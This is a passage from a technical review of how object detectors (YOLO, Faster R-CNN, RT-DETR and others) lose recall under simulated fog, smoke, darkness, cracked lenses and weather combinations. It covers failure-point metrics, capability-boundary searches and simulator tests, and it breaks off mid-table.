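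The detectors are Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, one from each of the main design families, and all three were trained only on clear images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept the thresholds they had chosen on clear images and scored each detector with the same evaluation program, since different vendors' programs may count matches differently.

The severity levels were checked using a measurable property for each corruption, such as mean brightness for low light or overall contrast for smoke. Across 20 images, the property's average moved in the expected direction from one level to the next. This check didn't work for rain, because streaks add edges to an image while the accompanying blur removes them, so the rain levels are based on settings such as the number and length of the streaks. The check only establishes an order within a corruption, so level 3 smoke and level 3 rain are not necessarily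 equally hard.

The table gives recall at severity 3.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN, SARD | RT-DETR, SARD | YOLOv11, SARD | All three, HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.745–0.792 |
| Rain | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.003–0.056 |
| Sun glare | 0.629 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.614–0.682 |
| Standing flood water | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.495 | 0.326–0.472 |
| Motion blur | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.000–0.003 |
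| Smoke | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 | 0.148–0.407 |
| Muddy water | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.024–0.163 |
| Firelit haze | 0.407 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.086–0.401 |
| Dust | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.071–0.104 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On SARD, YOLOv11's recall for people is 0.891 in clear air and 0.855 in rain, but it falls to 0.391 in smoke, 0.058 in dust and zero in low light. Its average over the nine corruptions is 0.36, which is close to its recall in smoke but far from its recall in most of the others. Averages by disaster family also combine very different results. YOLOv11 loses 41 percent of its recall in the storm family on SARD, a figure that combines a small loss in rain with a far larger one in low light.

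Which detector is best depends on the condition. On SARD, Faster R-CNN finds about four times as many people as YOLOv11 in firelit haze, but fewer than YOLOv11 in smoke. The table makes sun glare look mild because it leaves out false alarms. Under glare, Faster R-CNN's precision on SARD fell from 0.967 to 0.513, so about half the boxes on the operator's screen would be wrong.

The fixed confidence threshold accounts for part of the loss under some conditions. In severity 3 smoke on SARD, YOLOv11 kept 44 percent of its recall on clear images but 62 percent of its mAP@50. A lower threshold would therefore detect some of the people it missed.

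### Testing the zero in low light

The low-light program converts pixel values to approximate amounts of light and multiplies them by a gain. It then shifts the colours slightly towards blue, adds the noise that a sensor produces in dim light and converts the result back to an ordinary image. The three gains are 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045, which reduce exposure by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare the lowest gain to dim dusk, not darkness.

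Where recall fell to zero at severity 3, a lower score threshold would have found almost none of the missed people, because mAP@50 was at most 0.010 for any detector on either collection. The threshold matters more at the mildest level, where RT-DETR kept 29 percent of its clear-image recall on SARD but 45 percent of its clear-image mAP@50.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also resampled the test images 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and every resample gave zero. As they note, no other result was possible, because resampling a set with no detections can't produce one. When an event never occurs in n trials, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its rate at about 3/n, which would be 0.3 percent recall for SARD and 0.9 percent for HERIDAL. People who appear in several neighbouring frames aren't independent trials, so the true limits are somewhat higher, but recall is still very close to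 zero.

Training involves random choices, so a poor result from one run could be due to chance. Two more YOLOv11 models, trained on SARD from different random seeds, also scored zero at severity 3. At severity 1, recall ranged from 0.184 to 0.234 across the three models, which gives an idea of how much it can vary by chance.

To check the simulation against real darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest test images from VisDrone, a collection of drone images, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. The SARD-trained YOLOv11, run at its usual threshold, found 2 of the 759 people in them. This result agrees with the simulation, but the test had no daytime images of the same places, so it does not isolate the effect of darkness.

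A detector may also fail because the darkened image no longer contains enough information to find anyone. That was clearly not why RT-DETR found no one at severity 1 on HERIDAL, since Faster R-CNN found 45 percent of the people in the same images. For severity 3, Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the SARD detectors further, adding one darkened copy of every training image at severity 1 or 2 but none at severity 3.

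| Detector | Recall at severity 3, before | After | Average change in recall in the 24 other degraded conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.000 | 0.188 | −0.019 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.121 | +0.037 |
| RT-DETR | 0.000 | 0.059 | −0.043 |

Some usable information therefore survives at severity 3, and the detectors fail partly because their training lacked dark images. But the best retrained detector still misses four people in five. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real night conditions, since the retrained YOLOv11 found only 4 of the 759 people in the VisDrone images.

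After the retraining, RT-DETR got worse by more than 0.03 in 17 of the 24 other conditions and lost 0.030 on clear images. Faster R-CNN improved on average, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani also chose a new threshold for it using clear images, lowering it from 0.96 to 0.65. Its scores from before and after retraining are therefore not quite comparable, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the lower threshold.

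### Smoke, dust and blur

Dust reduced recall more than smoke in all 18 combinations of detector, collection and severity. At severity 3, the two leave the image with almost the same overall contrast (0.049 for dust, 0.048 for smoke) and let through almost the same share of the light (24 and 25 percent on average). Both corruptions use the fog equation, but their transmission varies in random patches instead of with distance. The dust is brown instead of grey, has finer, stronger patches, and includes a coarse grain that imitates particles near the lens. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences causes the larger drop in recall.

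The contrast measure may explain the difference. It records how much brightness varies across the whole image, whatever the cause, so specks of dust and patches of thicker haze add to it just as a person against a hillside does. Two images can therefore have equal contrast even though less of it comes from the scene in one of them. The grain in severity 3 dust has an amplitude of 0.04, which is large beside a total contrast of 0.049. If this explanation is right, removing the grain should bring the two results closer together. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a different experiment, swapping the colours of the smoke and dust while leaving the patches alone, which would show whether colour matters.

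With motion blur at severity 3, the detectors still find 33 to 48 percent of the people on SARD but almost nobody on HERIDAL. This difference does not show that camera shake does more harm at high altitude, because the blur is much longer on HERIDAL. The program sets its length at 25 pixels for every 1,000 pixels of the image's longer side, which comes to 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD. Most people in both collections have boxes between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels in area, so the blur is longer than most of the people on HERIDAL but only a fraction of their size on SARD.

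Rain gives the same reversal, because the length of the streaks and the softening of the image also grow with the frame. This scaling has some physical basis, since a camera shake through a given angle smears the view across the same fraction of the frame however many pixels the camera has. But a recall figure for blur or rain therefore applies only to one combination of image size and target size. Repeating the test with blur set relative to the size of the people would show whether altitude has any effect of its own.

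### Misses without a trace

Degrading an image can make a detector misplace its boxes or miss objects entirely. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared these effects by taking the people a detector found in both the clear and the degraded image and calculating the IoU of each person's two boxes. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the average IoU never fell below 0.78, even in conditions where recall was close to zero, so most boxes either stayed on the person or disappeared. Under low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 at severity 1 to 8 at severity 2 and none at severity 3.

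This measure is a little too favourable. If a box drifts until its IoU with the true box is below 0.5, the evaluator counts a miss and the box drops out of the comparison, although the operator would still see it on the screen. Motion blur on HERIDAL probably produced some such boxes. At severity 1, only 34 people remained in the comparison for YOLOv11, with an average IoU of 0.62.

In the other conditions, the operator sees only an empty frame and no misplaced box to raise suspicion, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani want crews to know the weak conditions in advance. They propose that a report on any search-and-rescue detector should include at least:

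1. recall in each named condition, such as night, smoke or rain, at the one threshold that crews will use;
2. a measure that does not depend on the threshold, to distinguish low scores from absent detections;
3. for blur and rain, the image size and the typical size of a person in pixels;
4. precision in each condition, because some conditions add false alarms;
5. for any attempted remedy, its effect in all conditions and on real images.

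Sample size would be a useful sixth item. The HERIDAL test images contain only 337 people, so the 95 percent interval for Faster R-CNN's recall in clear air runs from 0.66 to 0.83, and the small gaps in scores on that collection are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

The benchmark has other limits. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose severities from mild to severe without fitting them to measurements from real fires or floods. Most results come from a single training run per detector and collection, and the additional seeds and low-light retraining cover only SARD. The SARD images come from a resized copy of 5,755 images, while the original documentation lists 1,981 frames. Spot checks suggested that the surplus images are distinct frames, but reproducing the figures requires the same copy.

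### Small drones in synthetic fog

In a July 2026 study, Pouladi and colleagues looked for small drones against the sky. They used five fog levels, with β values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6 and depth measured on a relative scale from 0 to 1. At these levels, 67, 45, 20, 9 and 3 percent of the light from the farthest point in the scene reaches the camera.

The team trained three sizes of YOLO11 on clear images and tested them on clear and foggy copies of the same scenes. As the fog thickened, recall fell much more sharply than precision, which fluctuated but stayed fairly high. mAP@50:95 dropped further than mAP@50 in heavy fog, a sign that the remaining boxes also fitted the objects less closely.

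They then cleaned the foggy images with DehazeFormer, a neural network that removes haze, and ran the detectors again. Recall and mAP improved, particularly in moderate and heavy fog, but stayed below their clear-air values. Training the detectors on foggy images helped more. After that training, dehazing made little difference and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

Pouladi and colleagues present the detection results as curves, but they give exact figures for video, in which a tracking program links the detections from frame to frame. Their main measure, multiple object tracking accuracy, is

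MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / (true objects, summed over frames)

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. The table shows MOTA for the ByteTrack tracker on one of the videos. "Mixed" detectors were trained on a set in which half the images were foggy.

| Detector and training | Clear video | β = 1.6, foggy | β = 1.6, dehazed | β = 3.6, foggy | β = 3.6, dehazed |
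|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (YOLO11n), clear | 1.000 | 0.265 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Small, mixed | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.566 | 0.663 |
| Medium (YOLO11s), clear | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Medium, mixed | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.578 | 0.108 |
| Large (YOLO11m), clear | 0.892 | 0.843 | 0.928 | 0.000 | −0.578 |
| Large, mixed | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.373 | 0.422 |

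In the thickest fog, all three detectors trained only on clear images scored zero on MOTA. A second measure, of how consistently the tracker followed each object, was also zero, so the tracker had not followed the drone. Dehazing restored almost all of the small detector's performance at β = 1.6 and part of it at β = 3.6, but it lowered the large detector's MOTA to −0.578 at β = 3.6. Misses alone can't push MOTA below zero, so this score means there were at least 58 false alarms or identity switches for every 100 appearances of the drone.

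Results varied between videos, and in one the detectors did poorly even in clear air. Both remedies also had advantages they would not have outdoors. The dehazing network was trained on fog made by the same program that produced the test images, and the fog-trained detectors had been trained on all five test levels. AegisBench, by contrast, kept its darkest level out of training. Pouladi and colleagues did not test on real fog and say their results don't establish how the detectors would perform in it.

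### Cracked glass

A crack in the glass affects only the objects behind it, unlike fog or darkness, which affect the whole frame. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore overlaid crack patterns on test images and scored only the objects in the cracked region. They used 10,000 patterns from their simulator and another 10,000 made by shifting, flipping and cropping their 65 pictures of real broken glass. They promise detection failure rates in the abstract, but report average precision for each class, in percent, at an IoU cut-off of 0.5.

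| Images and detector | Class | No cracks | Simulated cracks | Real crack patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6 | 17.8 | 69.7 |
| | Car | 59.0 | 57.7 | 50.7 |
| | Truck | 12.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| | Car | 80.4 | 56.8 | 70.1 |
| | Truck | 62.0 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Person | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| | Food | 35.3 | 30.7 | 28.1 |
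| | Vehicles | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

KITTI and BDD100K are collections of driving images, and PVTv2 is a transformer-based model. Since each detector ran on a different collection, the table can't show which design is least affected by cracks. On BDD100K, simulated cracks reduced average precision by 61 percent for pedestrians, 29 percent for cars and 16 percent for trucks. The loss may be smaller for larger objects because a crack covers a smaller part of them, but on KITTI trucks had the largest loss, about 70 percent.

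Unexpectedly, real crack patterns nearly tripled the average precision for pedestrians on KITTI. Prabhakar and colleagues connect this with their footage through a cracked windscreen, in which a crack gave a car a sharper edge and YOLOv8's confidence score for the car rose from 0.75 to 0.92. The increase could also come from comparing different groups of pedestrians, if the figure without cracks covers all pedestrians and the figure with cracks covers only those behind a crack.

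The COCO rows also raise doubts about the scoring. They give Faster R-CNN an average precision of 0.035 percent for people in undamaged images, which would mean that it finds almost nobody. The same type of detector averaged 36 percent over all COCO classes in the tests by Michaelis and colleagues. An earlier version of the study, *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, 2024), reported 0.03 percent for YOLOv8 on COCO. Two different detectors are unlikely to fail this badly on clear photographs, so the fault probably lies in the labels or the evaluation.

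On BDD100K, simulated cracks also reduced average precision for pedestrians by more than three times as much as real crack patterns did, even though the two sets of patterns looked similar by a statistical measure of the difference between image sets. The distance between them was 0.36, compared with 2.43 between street scenes and photographs of cats. A clearer test would run all three detectors on one collection and count how many of the same objects each finds with and without the crack.

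## Searches for the severity at which detection fails

Tests at fixed severity levels measure how much recall remains at a given level, such as level 3. Testers can also search for the severity at which detection stops being acceptable. That point may lie between two fixed levels, and recall can drop steeply around it.

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained the detector YOLOv5m on clear images of drones and tested it at ten fog densities, with β from 0.05 to 0.14. The fog program assigns distance by position in the frame, so these values are not losses per metre. mAP@50:95 fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.022 in the thickest fog, and about 70 percent of that loss had occurred by the third density, where recall had fallen from 0.919 to 0.382. A test with only clear air and the thickest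 fog would not have shown that most of the loss came at the lowest densities.

The failure point also depends on the mAP the task requires. If the task requires 0.35, this detector passes at a β of 0.05, where it scores 0.373, and fails at a β of 0.06, where it scores 0.278. If the task requires only 0.25, the detector still passes at a β of 0.06.

### The first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, avoid choosing a required score. They count an image as a failure as soon as the detector's output differs from its output on the clear version. Let x be a clear image, φ(x, i) the same image with fog or another condition added at severity i, from 0 to 1, and M the detector's output, a class and a box. Two outputs agree if the classes are the same and the boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount.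 The first failure coefficient (FFC) of an image is

FFC(x) = the smallest i for which M(φ(x, i)) disagrees with M(x)

If the detector detects the same car at every setting up to 0.475 and misses it at 0.5, the image scores 0.5. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean of these scores over all test images, and higher is better. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that still alter a model's answer. Researchers in that field measure robustness by the average size of the smallest change that alters the answer.

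To find the coefficient, the program starts at zero and raises the severity in steps of 0.025 until the output changes, which takes up to 41 tests. Binary search would need about six, because it tests the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the first failure, and repeats. But it works only if failures are monotonic, meaning that a detector failing at one severity also fails at every higher one. If a detector loses a car at 0.2, finds it again from 0.4 to 0.7 and loses it for good at 0.8, the step-by-step search returns 0.2. Binary search tests 0.5, where the detector finds the car, so it discards all lower severities and ends at 0.8.

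Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors fail monotonically, so they used the slower search. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* found a steady fall in mAP, but this does not show that detectors fail monotonically, because an average over thousands of images can fall smoothly while detections of individual objects disappear and reappear.

An earlier method for image classifiers, *DeepCert* (2021), uses binary search to bracket the haze level at which a model fails. Its testing mode checks one level at a time, so the search could give the wrong bracket if the model fails at one level but recognises the object again at a higher one. Its formal mode checks all levels from zero up to a limit. The result of this check is monotonic by definition, because a failure at 0.2 counts against every range that includes 0.2. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier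 for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) uses monotonicity to reduce the number of slow mathematical checks.

### Four detectors on one hundred images

Pettersen and Zhu took 60 images from dashcam footage and 40 from COCO. They applied seven filters from Automold, Ujjwal Saxena's library for adding weather and lighting effects to road images. The four detectors were YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s, Faster R-CNN and one they call Detectron2. Detectron2 is a software library containing several detectors, and they do not say which one they used.

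Applying seven conditions at 41 settings each to 100 images produces 28,700 images, half of the 57,400 that Pettersen and Zhu report. Their second experiment used another 100 images, which would account for the difference. The table gives the AFFC, with the standard deviation across images in brackets.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 (0.184) | 0.611 (0.275) | 0.590 (0.261) | 0.542 (0.251) |
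| Rain | 0.621 (0.204) | 0.402 (0.239) | 0.394 (0.259) | 0.404 (0.209) |
| Snow | 0.365 (0.178) | 0.151 (0.177) | 0.193 (0.233) | 0.125 (0.201) |
| Shadow | 0.512 (0.038) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.104 (0.160) |
| Sun flare | 0.844 (0.136) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.545 (0.367) |
| Brightening | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.250 (0.287) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.165 (0.278) |
| Darkening | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.885 (0.275) |
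| Average | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

Faster R-CNN leads in every condition. The two YOLO models are too close to rank. In fog their averages differ by 0.021, and each average has a standard error of about 0.027. The strangest result is for brightening, where Faster R-CNN never failed on any image, while the other three failed at about a fifth of full severity on average. Detectron2's own collection includes versions of Faster R-CNN, so a gap this wide is a reason to check that the program compared all four detectors' outputs in the same way.

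### Why the average is not a safe limit

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN's fog score of 0.70 marks the point above which relying on it becomes dangerous. They add that a safe threshold may need to take the standard deviation into account, and it makes a large difference. If the coefficients follow a roughly normal distribution, half the images have already failed by 0.70. The severity at which 5 percent have failed is

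0.700 − 1.645 × 0.184 = 0.40

It is 0.27 for 1 percent. The same calculation for 5 percent gives 0.16 for YOLOv11s and 0.13 for Detectron2. Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv11s grows from 0.09 to 0.24 because Faster R-CNN's results vary less from image to image.

The normal curve is only a rough guide. It puts the 5 percent point for Detectron2 in sun flare below zero, which is impossible. Coefficients also cannot exceed 1, and an image that never fails scores 1 however much more it could have withstood. Publishing all 100 coefficients and reading off the fifth lowest would be better.

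A hundred images are also too few to support a strict limit. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detection, calculates that selecting a threshold for a 1 percent error limit takes at least 299 independent test units without an error, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would pass 299 tests in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time. A limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 such units. By the 3/n rule of thumb, even if none of 100 images failed at some fog setting, the true failure rate there could be about 3 percent.

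### The same answer or the right one

The first failure coefficient compares a detector's answers on altered images with its own answer on the clear image. Hu, Salay and colleagues call this prediction-preservation in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They distinguish it from correctness-preservation, which compares the model's performance against the true labels before and after the change. If a detector mistakes a van for a bus in clear air and in every density of fog, the image still scores 1 because the answer never changes.

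Pettersen and Zhu also reduce each image to the one object that the detector recognises best, and acknowledge that this may have caused errors. The detector may still find a large car nearby long after fog has hidden the pedestrians behind it, and the image will not yet count as a failure. Conversely, if a car and a bus have nearly equal confidence scores, light fog may change which one ranks higher, so the output appears to have changed even though the detector still finds both.

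To decide how much degradation a model should withstand, Hu and colleagues tested about 2,000 people on altered pictures of cars. They measured how much change leaves human recognition unaffected, and they require a model to cope with the same range. For frost, accuracy should not fall until the visual change exceeds 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their experiments cover image classification, but the method gives developers a target before testing starts, whereas the first failure coefficient measures only the point at which a model stops giving the same answer.

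### What the severity settings do to the image

A coefficient of 0.70 is meaningful only if the filter changes the image steadily as the setting rises. As Saxena describes it, the fog filter brightens and blurs random patches, placed so that the fog looks thicker towards the far end of the road. The filter doesn't use distances from the scene, so its settings don't correspond to specific levels of visibility. Pettersen and Zhu say that anyone using such a threshold in practice must first calibrate the fog setting against visibility and the rain setting against rainfall.

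The snow filter is less suited to binary search, because all four detectors' average confidence dropped sharply between severities of 0 and 0.025 and then gradually recovered. Saxena's filter takes the pixels below a brightness cut-off and multiplies their lightness by 2.5. In a copy of the library's code published by Tencent Cloud, the cut-off is 85 out of 255 at a severity of zero and rises to about 212 at full severity. Even the lowest setting therefore turns a dark pixel of 80 into a pale one of 200, brighter than a neighbour at 120 that the filter leaves alone. At high settings, the filter brightens both pixels, so fewer of these reversals remain, which may be why confidence recovers. Binary search needs detection to keep failing once severity passes some threshold, and that would not hold if a detector lost a car at 0.025 and found it again at 0.5.

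Detection confidence in simulated rain fell in two steps, at severities near 0.4 and 0.6. The library has three types of rain (drizzle, heavy and torrential), which would produce two steps if the severity setting switched from one to the next. Something similar may explain Faster R-CNN's result for shadow, where a standard deviation of 0.038 means that nearly every image failed at about 0.5. The shadow filter takes a whole number of shadows from 1 to 10, so it can't provide 40 distinct steps.

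Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can operate at night, because confidence stayed high until darkening reached a severity of 0.90 or more. The Automold filter only scales down lightness, so an image at 0.90 has a tenth of its original lightness but no added noise, and most of the detail remains. The darkest level in AegisBench reduced recall to zero, but its targets were small figures seen from a drone and its program added sensor noise.

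### Does retraining move the failure point?

Pettersen and Zhu's second experiment tested four detectors from the Oxford Brookes University autonomous racing team. All are based on YOLOv5s and find the coloured cones that mark a track. On 100 track images, the version without weather training had an AFFC of 83.9 percent over the seven conditions. Further training on simulated versions of all seven conditions raised it to 89.6 percent. Two later versions with still more training scored slightly lower, but above the original.

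The average combines gains and losses. The first retrained version raised the sun-flare score from 65 to 92.5 percent, and all three retrained versions withstood every level of brightening, while the original scored 86.7 percent. In snow, the best retrained version scored 69.7 percent, below the original's 72.4. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that too much extra training can make a model forget what it had learned, but the snow filter's jump makes the lower snow score hard to interpret.

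The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of weather training. The first retrained version also learned from extra images of orange cones, which were scarce in the original training set, and the same filters produced both the training and test conditions. Since the coefficient compares each version with its own output on clear images, it can't show whether retraining affected recall in clear air. The choice of images and objects seems to matter more than the retraining. The general-purpose YOLOv5s scored 43.0 percent on road scenes, and the cone detector built on it scored almost twice that before any weather training.

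Levy Birkental and colleagues did measure how training on fog affects detection in clear air. After training on equal numbers of clear and foggy images, their detector had an mAP of 0.365 at a β of 0.10, about what the original scored at 0.05, so it withstood roughly twice the fog density. Its mAP on clear images fell by 9.1 percent, from 0.567 to 0.515. If a task required an mAP of 0.55, the fog-trained detector would fall short even in clear air. The training images covered all ten test densities, which probably favours the retrained model.

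### Limits for several conditions at once

Separate limits for fog and darkness do not show what happens on a foggy night. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, therefore varied the conditions together. They define a detector's capability boundary as the line or surface that separates the combinations in which it meets a required score from those in which it does not. The score is F1:

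F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. A detector that finds 60 of 100 vehicles and raises four false alarms has an F1 of 120/164, or 0.73.

Li and colleagues set the requirement at 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached on clear images. This makes the detectors comparable, but it is not a safety standard. A detector with no false alarms can pass with a recall of 0.48, which means missing more than half the vehicles.

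They edited all 7,481 labelled KITTI training images to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. A fog level of 1 corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres, and a level of 0.5 corresponds to 100 metres. Applying the conditions singly, in pairs and in groups of three gives 4,201 different settings, excluding those that combine rain with falling snow.

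| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog 0.5 and low light 1.0 | Settings that meet 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s is the best detector in clear air but the only one to fail in this combination of fog and darkness. It fails by only 0.007, though, and it rarely fails where Faster R-CNN passes. That happens at 28 settings, while the reverse happens at 769. RT-DETR-L starts close to the requirement, so a small drop is enough to make it fail. All three ran at a confidence threshold of 0.25, and since confidence scores aren't comparable between models, a different threshold might have given RT-DETR-L a larger margin.

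### Finding the boundary with few tests

Three conditions at nine levels each give 729 combinations. Testing all of them on every KITTI image would mean running each detector about 5.5 million times. Li and colleagues test fewer combinations by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested combinations from nearby measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

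The ALONSO method begins with 11 tests, at the centre and corners of the grid and at two random points. For each untested combination, it calculates the probability p that F1 is at least 0.65. It then chooses the test that should most reduce the sum of p(1 − p) over the grid. This quantity is greatest when p is one half and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. A test near the suspected boundary is often the best choice because its result also reduces uncertainty about neighbouring combinations.

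For example, one search tested YOLO11s with only fog and low light. The estimated F1 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658, with a 0.54 probability of meeting the requirement. The eighth test measured F1 at those settings as 0.643, which failed. The fifteenth test, at the same light level but with fog at 0.375, measured 0.668, which passed. Linear interpolation between the two results gives the required F1 of 0.65 at a fog setting of 0.465, or a visibility of about 107 metres.

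Testing stops when at most a tenth of the grid is uncertain at three updates in a row. With three conditions, this took 69 tests on average. By then, ALONSO had wrongly passed at most 5 percent of the failing combinations and wrongly rejected at most 5 percent of the passing ones in 188 of 190 runs. Choosing tests at random met both limits in only 44 runs, after an average of 112 tests. ALONSO's two unsuccessful runs involved Faster R-CNN, which failed at only six combinations in one run and thirteen in the other. The search missed one failing combination in each. The method does not require failures to be monotonic, but it assumes that similar settings give similar scores, so it can miss a small cluster of failing combinations.

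ALONSO passes an untested combination whenever its estimated F1 is at least 0.65, even if the estimate is very uncertain. Before the eighth test, it would have passed the combination that turned out to fail. The stricter rule in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) accepts a condition as safe only when the Gaussian process gives a chosen level of confidence. This rule excludes some usable conditions, but it is better when wrongly passing a condition is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one.

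### Borrowing a boundary

Li and colleagues tested whether a boundary learned from one detector could be used for another, which would avoid measuring a new one for every detector. At settings between the points of their grid, a boundary learned from the detector's own results was wrong 0.95 percent of the time, and one learned from another detector's results was wrong 34.5 percent of the time. Using a shared boundary shape with a constant correction for each detector's overall level reduced the error to 12.3 percent, or 5.2 percent with three times as many measurements. A constant correction cannot account for one detector performing better in fog and another in darkness.

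The boundary also varies from frame to frame. In three consecutive frames from one drive, YOLO11s met the requirement with fog alone or low light alone, each at severity 0.25. With both together, it found two, one and then two of the four vehicles, so its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and then returned to 0.67. A boundary for a whole collection of images can hide such drops.

Li and colleagues predicted the boundary for a new frame from a clear image of it and measurements from similar frames on the same drive. The predictions were right for 77.8 percent of settings, and for 82.0 percent after four tests on the new frame. Even with those tests, the method predicted a pass for 16 percent of the settings that failed.

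Much of this accuracy depends on having measurements from almost the same view. Li and colleagues tried copying the boundary of the most similar frame. This method was wrong in 24 percent of decisions when they held out individual frames at random, but in 39 percent when they held out a continuous stretch of the drive. Using the drive's average boundary for that stretch was wrong 38 percent of the time, so matching frames by appearance no longer helped. The boundaries have not been tested in natural weather on a new route.

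## Tests in rendered scenes with weather, occlusion and distance varied together

In a scene drawn by a graphics engine, a tester can vary fog, sun height, obstructions and the distance to a pedestrian together, then test another detector on exactly the same combination. Many of these tests run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The simulator also supplies exact distances and the exact share of each object that is hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a study of how to recognise partly hidden pedestrians, rendered 573 CARLA frames with and without the obstructing objects. Of the 3,293 pedestrians, 1,493 had less than 80 percent of their pixels visible.

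### From 3DB to paired driving scenes

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early general tool for such tests. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects, a set of backgrounds and a list of "controls", such as rotation, zoom and surface texture. The program renders combinations of these, runs a vision model on each image and logs the results. 3DB works with object detectors, but its case studies test an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 16 kinds of object.

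In one case study, the classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at a zoom factor of two, but it failed at that zoom in front of one sunlit mountain landscape. Varying zoom and background together revealed this failure, which an average over all backgrounds would have hidden. Background also mattered on its own, as average accuracy in front of a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard.

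Later projects built whole driving scenes. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) review several of them in *FogDrive*. SHIFT (2022) has more than 2.5 million CARLA frames in continuously varying weather, but it does not repeat the same scene at fixed fog levels. SCOPE (2024) adds three fog densities to camera and lidar data, but in only about 40 scenarios. FogDrive has 666 scenes, each in clear air and at three fog levels.

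### One stop sign in 972 scenes

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well five models detected a stop sign as weather, obstructions and distance varied. A simulated car drove towards the sign at 48 km/h (30 mph). The models were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, all trained on COCO photographs.

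At each distance, the researchers record the five confidence scores, replace any score below 0.20 with zero, and calculate the mean and standard deviation. The mean should reach 0.75 while the car still has room to stop comfortably. The stopping distance in metres is

sr / 3.6 + s² / (250f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. A one-second reaction and a friction of 0.75, typical of dry asphalt, give about 25.8 metres. The simulated tests use a limit of 25.55 metres.

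Vassilev and colleagues measure sensitivity by the standard deviation of the five models' scores, reasoning that the scores differ more when a scene is hard. If three models score 0.9 and two score zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. But the standard deviation is zero both when all five models miss the sign and when all five are certain of it. The researchers therefore take a low standard deviation with a low mean to indicate that every model has failed.

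Neither number measures recall. The 0.75 requirement is stricter than it looks, because if one model misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94. A model that usually gives low scores can also lower the mean even when it detects the sign.

The first experiment used three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction, and combined them with four levels of obstruction to make 972 scenes (3⁵ × 4). A second experiment added 1,056 scenes with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and the sun's height had larger effects than the other weather settings. YOLOv8's average confidence fell as the fog setting rose from 0 to 67 percent, whether or not anything obstructed the sign. Its scores varied most in the thickest fog with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. The fog percentages are CARLA settings and don't correspond to stated visibilities.

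Vassilev and colleagues describe several scenes in detail. In the altered-sign scenes, they changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour.

| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Approximate distance at which the mean reaches 0.75 and stays there |
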